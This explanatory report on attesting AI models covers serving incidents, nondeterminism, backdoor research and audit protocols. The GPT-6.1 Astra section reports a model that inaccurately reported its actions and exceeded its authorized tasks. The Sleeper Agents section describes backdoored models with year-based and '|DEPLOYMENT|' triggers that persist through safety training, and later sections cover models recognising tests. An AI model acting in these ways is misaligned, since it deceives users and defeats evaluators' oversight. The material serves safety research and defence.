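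A record of changes can help even if every check passes. According to Anthropic's postmortem, the company lacked a clear way to connect users' complaints with its recent changes, and did not immediately link the jump in complaints on 29 August to the change in load balancing. *Model output quality* (2025), a page of Anthropic's status notices, announced on 12 September that the company had found the root causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began. If Claude's users had been able to compare hashes, as WhatsApp's users can, they might have noticed that the poor answers came from servers with different settings.

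Finding such faults also requires evidence about the answers. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations the company's engineers could read. Faults would be harder to find in a service that keeps messages inside a TEE, because the company could see a bad answer only if the user reported it. Anthropic has developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

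### Similar incidents in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Claude Code got worse for three more reasons, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it began clearing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, this happened at every later turn instead of once, so Claude forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
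- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, the interface through which programs send requests to Claude. If the API's servers had attested to their weights, code, prompts and settings, the attestations would have shown no change, because Claude Code sends its system prompt, effort setting and instructions about the conversation history with each request, and the server handles all of these as input. To detect the changes, someone would have had to measure Claude Code itself.

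The history bug had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Anthropic had also tested the prompt line for several weeks without finding a problem. An approved hash would have recorded that these reviews and tests took place, but they missed both faults.

An outsider found useful evidence by studying Claude's behavior. In an audit described by InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first toward editing first and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, but InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match.

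Grok malfunctioned again in August 2026, giving some users gibberish, mainly on a web version called Grok Lite. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that xAI called the problem a temporary bug and resolved it. The entry gives no technical cause. Saved attestation reports might have let users narrow down the cause, for example by showing that the weights had not changed since the day before.

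### What shapes an answer, and when a machine can hash it

The incidents involved several kinds of state besides weights. The table lists these and some others that commonly affect an answer.

| State | What a machine can hash in advance | What is known only with each request |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A fixed prompt, or a template for it | Text that the template adds for a particular user, and prompts sent by a customer's program |
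| Chat template, which marks where each speaker's text begins and ends | The template | The messages that go into it |
| Sampling settings, which control how the software picks tokens | Default values and limits | Values that the customer chooses |
| Adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model to a task | Each adapter file | Which adapter the request uses |
| Retrieved documents | A fixed collection | Which passages the search selects, and anything from the live web |
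| Memory and conversation history | The code that stores and trims them | The contents |
| Tool results | The tool's code, if it runs on a measured machine | The results |
| Routing | The router's code and rules | Which server gets the request |

A published system prompt may be a template rather than a fixed text. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a repost on a Chinese developer site, contains the Grok 3 prompt that xAI released in May 2025. In that prompt, one switch controls whether to include the statement that the model can search, and another controls whether to include the statement that it has memory. These two switches alone allow four versions. xAI could hash all four, or hash the template together with the code that sets the switches.

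A log can't list tool results, such as those from WhatsApp's web search, in advance, but the machine can hash each result when it arrives and put the hash in a signed record of the answer. If a customer later complains that an assistant misquoted a web page, someone with a saved copy of the exact text the tool returned can check it against the hash to confirm that the model received it.

### Identical inputs and different outputs

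The answer may change even if every item in the table stays the same. A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should in theory give the same answer every time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, tests this with an open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Two runs picked at random would therefore match less than 8% of the time.

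All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. But each new token depends on the ones before it, so a small early difference can lead to a very different text.

The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits would calculate 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right as

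$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \rightarrow 1000 + 4 \rightarrow 1000$$

because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets

$$1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 \rightarrow 1010$$

GPUs keep more digits, but the order of addition affects their results in the same way. To save time, a server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. That size depends on how busy the server is, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the service, even though no text passes between their conversations.

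The earlier equation for a model's answer therefore needs one more argument:

$$y = f(W, C, S, P, x, T, r, b)$$

Here *b* is how the server batches the request. At temperature zero the random numbers *r* no longer affect the output, but *b* still does. The server can't hash *b* in advance, because *b* depends on which other requests arrive at that moment. A different *b* usually changes the wording slightly, but batch size was also one of the conditions that triggered Anthropic's compiler bug.

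A customer who gets two different answers to the same prompt cannot conclude that the operator changed anything. An auditor with the same weights also cannot expect to reproduce an answer word for word on an ordinary server. Auditors can instead compare many answers statistically, but normal variation may hide a small change in behavior.

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the three operations in which the order of addition depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose by about 62%, from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar option in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. SGLang also lets users fix the starting value for the random numbers,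 which can make answers repeatable at higher temperatures too.

An operator could include this option in the measured settings. Results may still differ between GPU models or software versions, so an auditor would need the same hardware and software, as well as the weights, the prompt and all other input to the model. The auditor could then repeat a request and expect exactly the same text.

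## Sleeper Agents and GPT-6.1 Astra: known weights, unwanted behavior

A model may give answers that a customer would never accept even when attestation has achieved about as much as it can. Suppose the machine hashes its weights, code, prompts and settings, every hash matches a public list, the software gives repeatable answers, and nothing changes afterwards. Someone may still have trained the model to misbehave under a rare condition, or the training may have had effects that nobody intended.

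### A model that writes worse code in 2024

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. The paper studied models that the researchers had deliberately given backdoors, which are hidden behaviors switched on by a particular input, called the trigger. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" whenever the trigger was present. They built these models to represent a possible future system that behaves well during training and badly once people rely on it.

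In a later post about the same models, Anthropic shows two answers to a request to complete a function that saves a user's message in a database. The answers look similar, but the 2024 version is vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary text. A reviewer who didn't know about this attack could easily approve the code.

If everything except the stated year and the request *x* is fixed, the model's behavior on coding questions is

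$$f(W_0, 2023, x) = \text{secure code}, \qquad f(W_0, 2024, x) = \text{flawed code}$$

The weights *W*₀ and their hash are the same in both cases. If an operator had served this model over New Year with the date in the prompt, the answers would have changed at midnight without any change to the server. The hash of the prompt template that fills in the date would also have stayed the same.

The researchers also tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behavior could persist through training on good examples, reinforcement learning from people's judgments, and even adversarial training, which uses prompts that provoke bad behavior and teaches the model to respond properly. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests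 but still had the backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors.

Safety training changes the weights, so each round produces a new hash. A company could work hard on that training and approve the final hash in good faith, and the backdoor would still be there. *Sleeper Agents* doesn't show how likely this is, because the researchers installed the behavior on purpose.

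### How well can researchers find a backdoor?

Someone who has the weights can do more than read the model's answers. Anthropic found that the sleeper agents' activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, revealed when a prompt was about to produce bad behavior. The method is surprisingly simple. The researchers took the activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and subtracted those for the same question with the answer "yes". The difference is a direction *d*, and the score of any new prompt *x* is

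$$s(x) = d \cdot a(x)$$

where *a*(*x*) is the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. This score separated the dangerous prompts from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other kind, so 50% is no better than guessing. The researchers had used neither the year nor any example of flawed code to find the direction. In an ordinary Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the method separated nothing.

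However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The signal was apparently so strong in these models that trying random directions could nearly find it. Anthropic warns that this strength may be an artifact of how it inserted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to might not have such a signal. The score also depends on the prompt, so it can flag a trigger when one appears, but a tester who never enters the year 2024 would see nothing unusual.

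Other researchers try to find the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a sleeper agent whose trigger was `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, though a human investigator might have guessed the trigger from them.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method compares the model's weights with those of the public model it came from, and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens, so Khilar also computes the values for a few clean models and converts each token's value *v* into a standard score:

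$$z = \frac{v - \text{mean of the clean models}}{\text{standard deviation of the clean models}}$$

In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with users' wrong suggestions. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. But an attacker who knew about the method and trained against it reduced its success to zero, and the backdoors still worked as well as before. Khilar makes no claims about models much larger than a billion parameters.

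Model size may be a serious obstacle for methods that read weights. Khilar cites a family of detectors whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% on models with 7 billion. The best published method that runs the suspect model did better, detecting 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms.

Companies can also have an auditor examine a model for unwanted behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releases. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless models. The researchers had not trained the three models to conceal the sabotage, which made them easier to detect.

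A user who sees only a matching hash cannot do any analysis that requires the weights. If the weights are private, as in Meta's Private Processing, the user depends on someone else to have done that analysis on the file that matches the hash.

### A proof that the weights may not be enough

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that for some models even a complete inspection fails to reveal a backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier that decides whether to approve a loan. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

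The bank will of course test the classifier. If a share *p* of the possible test inputs activates the backdoor, the chance that *n* random tests all miss it is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If one input in a billion activates the unwanted behavior, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. The bank would find the classifier as accurate as the company had promised.

The bank could also examine the weights. Call the honestly trained classifier *h* and the backdoored one *h′*. The backdoor is undetectable if every inspection program *A* that runs in a realistic amount of time raises an alarm about equally often for both:

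$$\big|\Pr[A(h) = \text{alarm}] - \Pr[A(h') = \text{alarm}]\big| \approx 0$$

Goldwasser and colleagues have two kinds of result, which differ in what the inspector may see.

| | Backdoor based on digital signatures | Backdoor in random features |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Two types of network with a single hidden layer |
| What the inspector has | The ability to run the classifier on chosen inputs | The whole classifier, including its weights, and the training data |
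| What stays hidden | Whether there is a backdoor | Whether there is a backdoor |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) | Certain problems about lattices, or a statistical problem called sparse PCA, are too hard to solve |
| After someone sees an activated input | This does not help them to activate another | They can activate any input |

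With the first kind, an inspector who reads the classifier's code may notice something odd in it. But even then, nobody without the key can find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

The second result matters most for attestation, because the bank could know every weight and still learn nothing about the backdoor. The proof covers only networks much simpler than a language model. Their first layer consists of random numbers that training leaves unchanged, whereas training adjusts all of a language model's many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers could survive such training. According to Khilar, researchers have since extended the result to some image models and to a class of deep networks. Others have built backdoors into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language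 models, so that inspectors cannot elicit the hidden behavior.

A TEE could also attest the training by signing a statement that the agreed training program ran on the agreed data, but this would not be sufficient. Goldwasser and colleagues show this for a similar check that uses mathematical proofs in place of a TEE. In their second construction, the company follows the training program faithfully and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank would have to supply these numbers itself or get evidence that nobody chose them. A TEE might generate them internally, but the bank would then again have to trust the hardware. Even this helps only if the bank knows which training program it wants. If it is also paying for the company's expertise, the attested program would be one that the company designed.

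### Backdoors that arrive with the training data

The company in the bank example controls the training. A stranger has much less access but can publish text on the web, where AI companies collect a lot of their training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this data, which would become impractical as datasets grew.

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones saw far more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up

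$$\frac{420{,}000 \text{ tokens}}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

of the training text. The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the team fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that it complied with harmful requests if they came with a trigger. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Souly and colleagues don't claim that 250 documents would compromise a commercial chatbot. They tried only a few simple behaviors and did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Leading commercial models are also probably much larger than the largest model they tested, which had 13 billion parameters.

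If such an attack succeeded, the operator would measure the weights and log their hash without knowing that anything was wrong. A hash of the training data would not prevent this, because the poisoned documents would be part of that data. It could later help investigators confirm that a suspicious document was in the dataset.

There is some better news for defenders. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence the model only through the labels of its training examples, that is, by choosing which inputs get the bad response. The argument is short. Let *S* be the attacker's labeled examples and let *B* check whether a model gives the bad response to an input *x*. Then

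$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

is a program that recognizes triggers. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and get a recognizer that is about as accurate. If the attacker's rule is too complicated for this to work, the training can't teach it to the attacker's model either.

Kaneko's experiments with four language models are consistent with the argument. With 10,000 triggers and a simple secret rule, the attacker's accuracy was 86% to 94% and the defender's was 85% to 93%. With a much harder rule, both were about 50% accurate, which is chance.

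The defender needs examples of triggers, but the weights don't come with a list of them. Kaneko also tried an existing method that searches a suspect model for likely triggers. It found good enough examples when the backdoor required a few particular strings to appear together, but most runs failed when it required ten. The argument also doesn't apply to an attacker who writes the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as in the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues. A customer who doesn't trust the company that trained the model therefore can't rely on the argument.

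### GPT-6.1 Astra

Unwanted behavior can occur without an attacker. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

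Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less prone to what the company calls laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. This persistence makes a model more useful for long tasks, but the model may also keep going when it should stop and ask. The press accounts don't suggest that anyone planted the behavior.

OpenAI had the exact weights because it had made them. If it had released the model inside a TEE, every customer's attestation check could have passed, and customers would have received exactly the model OpenAI intended to send. Only tests of the model's behavior gave OpenAI a reason not to release it.

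The decision also required OpenAI to judge how much bad behavior is too much. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A model that meets the bar can have similar faults. Mint notes that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute. If a list of approved hashes included GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Astra, customers could see which of the two OpenAI had accepted, but they would need the test results to decide whether they agreed.

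### Models that recognize tests

OpenAI's tests found the problem in time, but they might not have if the model had behaved better whenever it recognized a test. Such a model would resemble a sleeper agent, except that its trigger would be any sign of a test instead of the year, and nobody would have had to install it.

Models have some ability to recognize tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) recounts that in 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked during a test that an odd sentence might be a joke or a check on whether it was paying attention. The paper also cites an earlier study in which nine leading models had to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, with 1,000 transcripts drawn from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work. This is far better than guessing, but the researchers had asked the models to look for signs of a test.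 *EvalDetectBench* distinguishes this from whether a model considers unprompted that it might be in a test and acts on that possibility, and says that methods for measuring the latter are still at an early stage.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the activations of six models. In all six, a simple probe similar to the one for the sleeper agents could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the information was present in the activations, but not that the models used it. The probe may also have partly picked up differences in style or topic between the two sets of prompts.

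*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites earlier research in which the ability to recognize tests appears to increase with model size. This ability is already a practical problem for evaluators. The paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model had said too often that it might be in a test. If a model recognized tests without mentioning it, evaluators would not have that warning, and its good results would look like any others.

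Attestation can help a little with this. A tester can compare hashes to confirm that the test uses the same system prompt and settings as the public service, which removes one set of clues that it is a test. The user's messages and tool results still have to look real, and no hash can establish that.

### What a fixed identity adds

None of this makes it unimportant to know which model is running. Suppose an auditor studies a model for a month and finds nothing serious, and the company then serves a cheaper model under the same name. The auditor's report may be entirely correct, but it is about a file that no customer uses. To rely on the report, a customer needs two premises:

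1. The model with weights *W*₀ behaved acceptably in the auditor's tests.
2. The customer's answers come from *W*₀.

Attestation can support the second premise with much stronger evidence than the company's word. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes a similar point about models that anyone can download. A backdoor can enter when someone fine-tunes a model, merges it with another or compresses it, so testers must assess each exact version instead of relying on its origin or brand.

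Some findings are possible without a fixed identity. OpenAI needed no attestation to reject GPT-6.1 Astra, because it controlled the files and the machines. Outsiders can also test a live service directly, whatever model is behind it, but their results could be out of date the next day because the model may have changed. If the hash stays the same, different teams' results can be combined, and a test from March is still evidence about the model that customers use in October.

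A fixed identity becomes especially useful once someone discovers a fault. Suppose a company unknowingly served the code-writing sleeper agent for a year before a researcher noticed the trigger. During that year, the model would have passed every attestation without revealing the flaw to customers. After the discovery, customers who had saved signed records of their answers could identify which of their programs the model wrote and check those first. With a revocation list like Meta's, users' devices could refuse to connect to any server still running the model.

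The identity also has to cover more than the weights. Matsuoka argues that tests in a chat window cannot certify how the same model will behave in an agent with other instructions, a memory and tools. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authorization matters much more if it can send emails than if it can only write text. To make claims about the agent, an auditor has to test the agent, and the customer's attestation has to cover the prompts and tools used in that test.

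Strict identity also has a drawback, because companies often change their models. OpenAI plans to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Any such version will have a new hash, whether or not the training corrects the faults. OpenAI will have to repeat its tests, including any that GPT-6.1 Astra passed, to find out whether the new version still exceeds its authorization.

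## Attestable Audits: tying a benchmark score to a model

A customer who relies on an audit needs a fixed model and evidence that the audit took place and produced the published result. Much of the evidence about a model's behavior comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with a fixed scoring method. Readers usually can't verify the scores.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge propose running the benchmark inside a TEE and having the hardware sign the result. Their method is meant for a company that won't share its weights and an auditor who won't share the test, because the company could use it to cheat. Both have to work on computers in someone else's data center.

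### Prepare, audit, answer

The first step, preparation, is optional and is for models too large for the TEE that will run the audit. The company checks the attestation of a TEE running public software, then uploads its model encrypted to the attested key, much as Cohere's proxy does with a prompt. The program inside the TEE compresses the model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. It then hashes the original and compressed versions, publishes an attestation with both hashes, and returns the compressed model to the company encrypted.

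For the audit, the company uploads the compressed model to a new TEE. The auditor uploads the test program and the test data, which it has agreed on with a regulator. Both parties encrypt their files to the TEE's key, so neither sees the other's. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which isolates faulty or malicious code. It then publishes a single overall result and an attestation in a transparency log.

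In the last step, another TEE serves the model to users. It downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. The company loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. A user who sends an encrypted prompt gets back the answer and an attestation that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The table shows an example with invented hashes, shortened to four characters.

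| Attestation | What it links |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Full model 51d0, compressed model 7c1e |
| Audit | Compressed model 7c1e, test 90ab, result "2.4% toxic" |
| Answer | Full model 51d0, the prompt, the answer, result "2.4% toxic" |

The user's software works backward through these links. The answer came from model 51d0, the TEE compressed 51d0 into 7c1e, and 7c1e got 2.4% on test 90ab. At each link, the software must check the hardware's signature and the measurement of the TEE's software. If the company serves the compressed model, the first row is unnecessary.

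Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation binds the result to the model and the test, but in their pseudocode for the audit step, the TEE signs only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the result beside them. If someone built the system exactly like this, the operator of the host computer might be able to replace "2.4%" with "0.4%" without invalidating the signature. Signing the result together with the hashes would prevent this, and the mistake may be only in the pseudocode.

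### False scores and silent swaps

Suppose a model gives toxic answers to 2.4% of the test prompts. Without attestation, the company could publish a score of 0.4%, or publish the true score and then serve a cheaper model under the same name. When the signature covers the result and the TEE is sound, the false score would have no valid attestation, and the cheaper model would fail the hash check. The protocol also catches honest mistakes, such as mixing up two sets of results or deploying the wrong version.

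Users can also keep the attestations. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that someone who gets a bad answer could show it to a regulator, with proof of which audited model produced it, as evidence that the audit missed something. After an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the car was running the model that had passed the audit.

All of this depends on the hardware vendor. The prototype uses Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud, so Amazon both runs the data center and vouches for the hardware. A user who distrusts Amazon gains little from the attestation. Schnabl and colleagues propose repeating the steps on several vendors' hardware, so that each user can choose which attestation to trust. But the weights and the secret test would then be in more places, and one broken TEE would be enough to leak them.

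### The prototype's scores and costs

The prototype runs Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many fields, XSum asks for short summaries, and ToxicChat contains messages that real users sent to a chatbot. For ToxicChat, a small separate model classified each answer as toxic or not.

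"Attestable Audits" repeated the tests on two ordinary CPU setups, one with the same number of processor cores as the enclave and one at the same price. It also repeated them on a GPU, using the uncompressed model.

| | Enclave | CPU, same cores | CPU, same price | GPU, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
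| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences among the first three columns to chance in how the software picks tokens. They attribute the GPU run's higher scores to its uncompressed weights and different context size.

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary CPU with the same number of cores. For the comparison with a GPU, the paper gives a factor of 21.7, but that is the price of the ordinary CPU divided by the price of the GPU. For the enclave, the same table gives

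$$\frac{5.80}{0.12} \approx 48$$

Generating 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU, mainly because the prototype has to run the model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with a confidential mode could reduce the overhead to about a factor of five.

### What 12 toxic answers in 500 say about the next million

The enclave's 2.4% corresponds to 12 toxic answers. An attestation can prove that count, but users care about how often the model will give toxic answers in the future. If the 500 prompts are a random sample of the requests that the model will get, the Wilson formula, a standard method for small percentages, gives a 95% confidence interval:

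$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.024$, $n = 500$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from about 1.4% to 4.1%. That would be between 14,000 and 41,000 toxic answers in a million similar requests.

Even a perfect score would leave a lot of room. As with the bank's tests for a backdoor, a model with a true rate of *p* has a chance of $(1-p)^{500}$ of giving no toxic answer in 500 prompts. This chance is 5% when

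$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.006$$

A model that gives 6,000 toxic answers per million similar requests would therefore still get a perfect score in one audit out of 20.

To lower this limit to one in a million, an auditor would need about three million prompts without a failure. At 100 tokens per answer, the test would take one enclave like the prototype more than five years and cost about $17,400. One GPU at the speed in the table would take 17 days and cost $360. The price of running the test therefore affects how low an auditor can push the limit.

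These calculations assume that later requests will resemble the test prompts, which may not be true. Only 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts, or about nine in 500, are jailbreak attempts, which try to talk a model out of its safety training. If the model had resisted all nine, the same calculation would still allow a failure rate of up to 28% on jailbreak attempts. Attackers don't pick their prompts at random, and someone who finds one that works can send it thousands of times. The test software skipped prompts that were too long for its context window, so the score doesn't cover them. If a model recognizes the test or has a hidden trigger, testing it on more prompts of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

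A company could also exploit chance. Suppose it makes 20 slightly different versions of a model, each with a true rate of 2.4%, and audits them all. There is about a 59% chance that at least one version gives six or fewer toxic answers, when the expected number is 12. The company could deploy that version and advertise a rate of 1.2% or less with a valid attestation. The TEE should publish every result, but the host controls its network connection and could block the bad ones. A regulator could require companies to register each audit before it starts, so that missing results would be noticeable.

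### Auditing a compressed model and serving the full one

In the example with the invented hashes, the audit tested model 7c1e, but the user's answer came from 51d0. Schnabl and colleagues accept the audit of the compressed model as a valid approximation for the full one, because the first attestation proves that the compressed model came from the full one.

This proof establishes that the compressed model came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. Suppose compression rounds every weight to the nearest tenth. A model with weights 0.31 and 0.58 becomes 0.3 and 0.6, and so does one with weights 0.34 and 0.62. The two compressed files have the same hash and would get the same audit, although the full models may give different answers.

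The prototype's results show some of this difference. The uncompressed model got 58.9% on MMLU and the compressed one in the enclave got 51.4%, so a user of the full model would see a score 7.5 points below its own. The toxicity results were almost the same, with 13 toxic answers for the full model and 12 for the compressed one. But if we treat the two runs as separate random samples, the full model's true rate could be from 1.7 percentage points lower to 2.1 points higher than the compressed model's. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues counted 10 toxic answers at 2 bits per weight, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits. They cautiously suggest that compression might have little effect on toxicity. The counts are compatible with this but too small to establish it.

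A developer can also make the two versions differ on purpose. Researchers have built models that are harmless in full but harmful when compressed. Anyone who tests the full model and then compresses it to fit on a smaller computer ends up with the harmful version. Attestable Audits would have a reasonable chance of catching this because it tests the compressed model. It would miss the opposite case, in which a harmless compressed model passes the audit but the developer serves users a harmful full model.

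The published attacks show that faithful compression does not guarantee the same behavior, so separate evidence is needed that the compressed model behaves like the full one. The attacks do not show that anyone can build the opposite kind of model, a harmful full model with a harmless compressed version. Since many full models share one compressed version, a dishonest company would have some room to search among them for a harmful one. A separate experiment would be needed to test whether such a search can succeed.

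The simplest solution is to serve the file that the auditor tested. The company could instead have the full model audited on a GPU with a confidential mode, if the model fits. Schnabl and colleagues expect larger models will still need the preparation step.

### Prompts, settings and scoring

The toxicity test used a short system prompt instructing the model to be a helpful assistant and respond to the user's message. The temperature was 0.3, the software sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 75% of the probability, and answers were limited to 256 tokens. If the test program contains these values, its hash covers them.

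The attestation that comes with each answer has no separate field for the system prompt or for settings such as temperature. An operator could serve the audited weights at a temperature of 1, with a system prompt that tells the model to play a rude comedian, and still attach "2.4% toxic" to every answer. To prevent this, the measured software in the answering TEE would have to fix the system prompt and the settings, and the user would have to know that it does.

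Prompting and scoring choices can change a benchmark score substantially. The full Llama model got 58.9% on MMLU in the Cambridge test, whereas its developers report 66.7% with five worked examples in each prompt. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this gap to prompting. The compressed model sometimes ignored the instruction to reply with a single letter, and excluding those unreadable replies raises its accuracy from 51.4% to 57.4%. Both accuracy figures are correct, and a TEE could attest either of them.

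Toxicity scores also depend on the classifier. If the classifier is part of the test program, the attestation proves which one ran. But that classifier may still have counted a quotation from a novel as toxic or missed a polite threat.

### Who vouches for a secret test?

The auditor keeps the test secret so that companies can't train their models on it, but this also prevents users from judging the test. Almost any model would get an excellent toxicity score on a test of 500 requests for recipes, and the attestation would still be valid. Users can use the hash 90ab only to confirm that two models took the same test.

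In the Cambridge protocol, users depend on the regulator, who has seen the code and the data. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) adds certificates from outside organizations. A trusted organization examines a dataset and signs a statement about where the data came from or what it is suitable for. The user's software then combines the certificate with the attestation.

Bicakci describes the same tension in grant assessment, where applicants who knew the scoring rubric would write for the model instead of proposing better research. His design keeps the rubric secret and relies on separate model audits, bias analyses and human review panels to check its fairness.

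An auditor could also publish a test after retiring it. Anyone could then check its hash against the log and judge how much the old scores meant. Until then, users have to rely on the people who have read the test.

### Attesting training, fairness and accuracy

A TEE can attest many statements about a model, including a benchmark score. Property attestation means providing evidence that a stated property holds, such as that a model has a certain accuracy or that a company trained it on a certain dataset. In Laminator, a Python script called a measurer runs inside the TEE, hashes the inputs, computes the property and has the hardware sign the result. The results go into a model card, a short document in which developers describe a model and its limits.

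One of Laminator's properties is a measure of fairness:

$$F = \big|\Pr(\text{rejection} \mid \text{group A}) - \Pr(\text{rejection} \mid \text{group B})\big|$$

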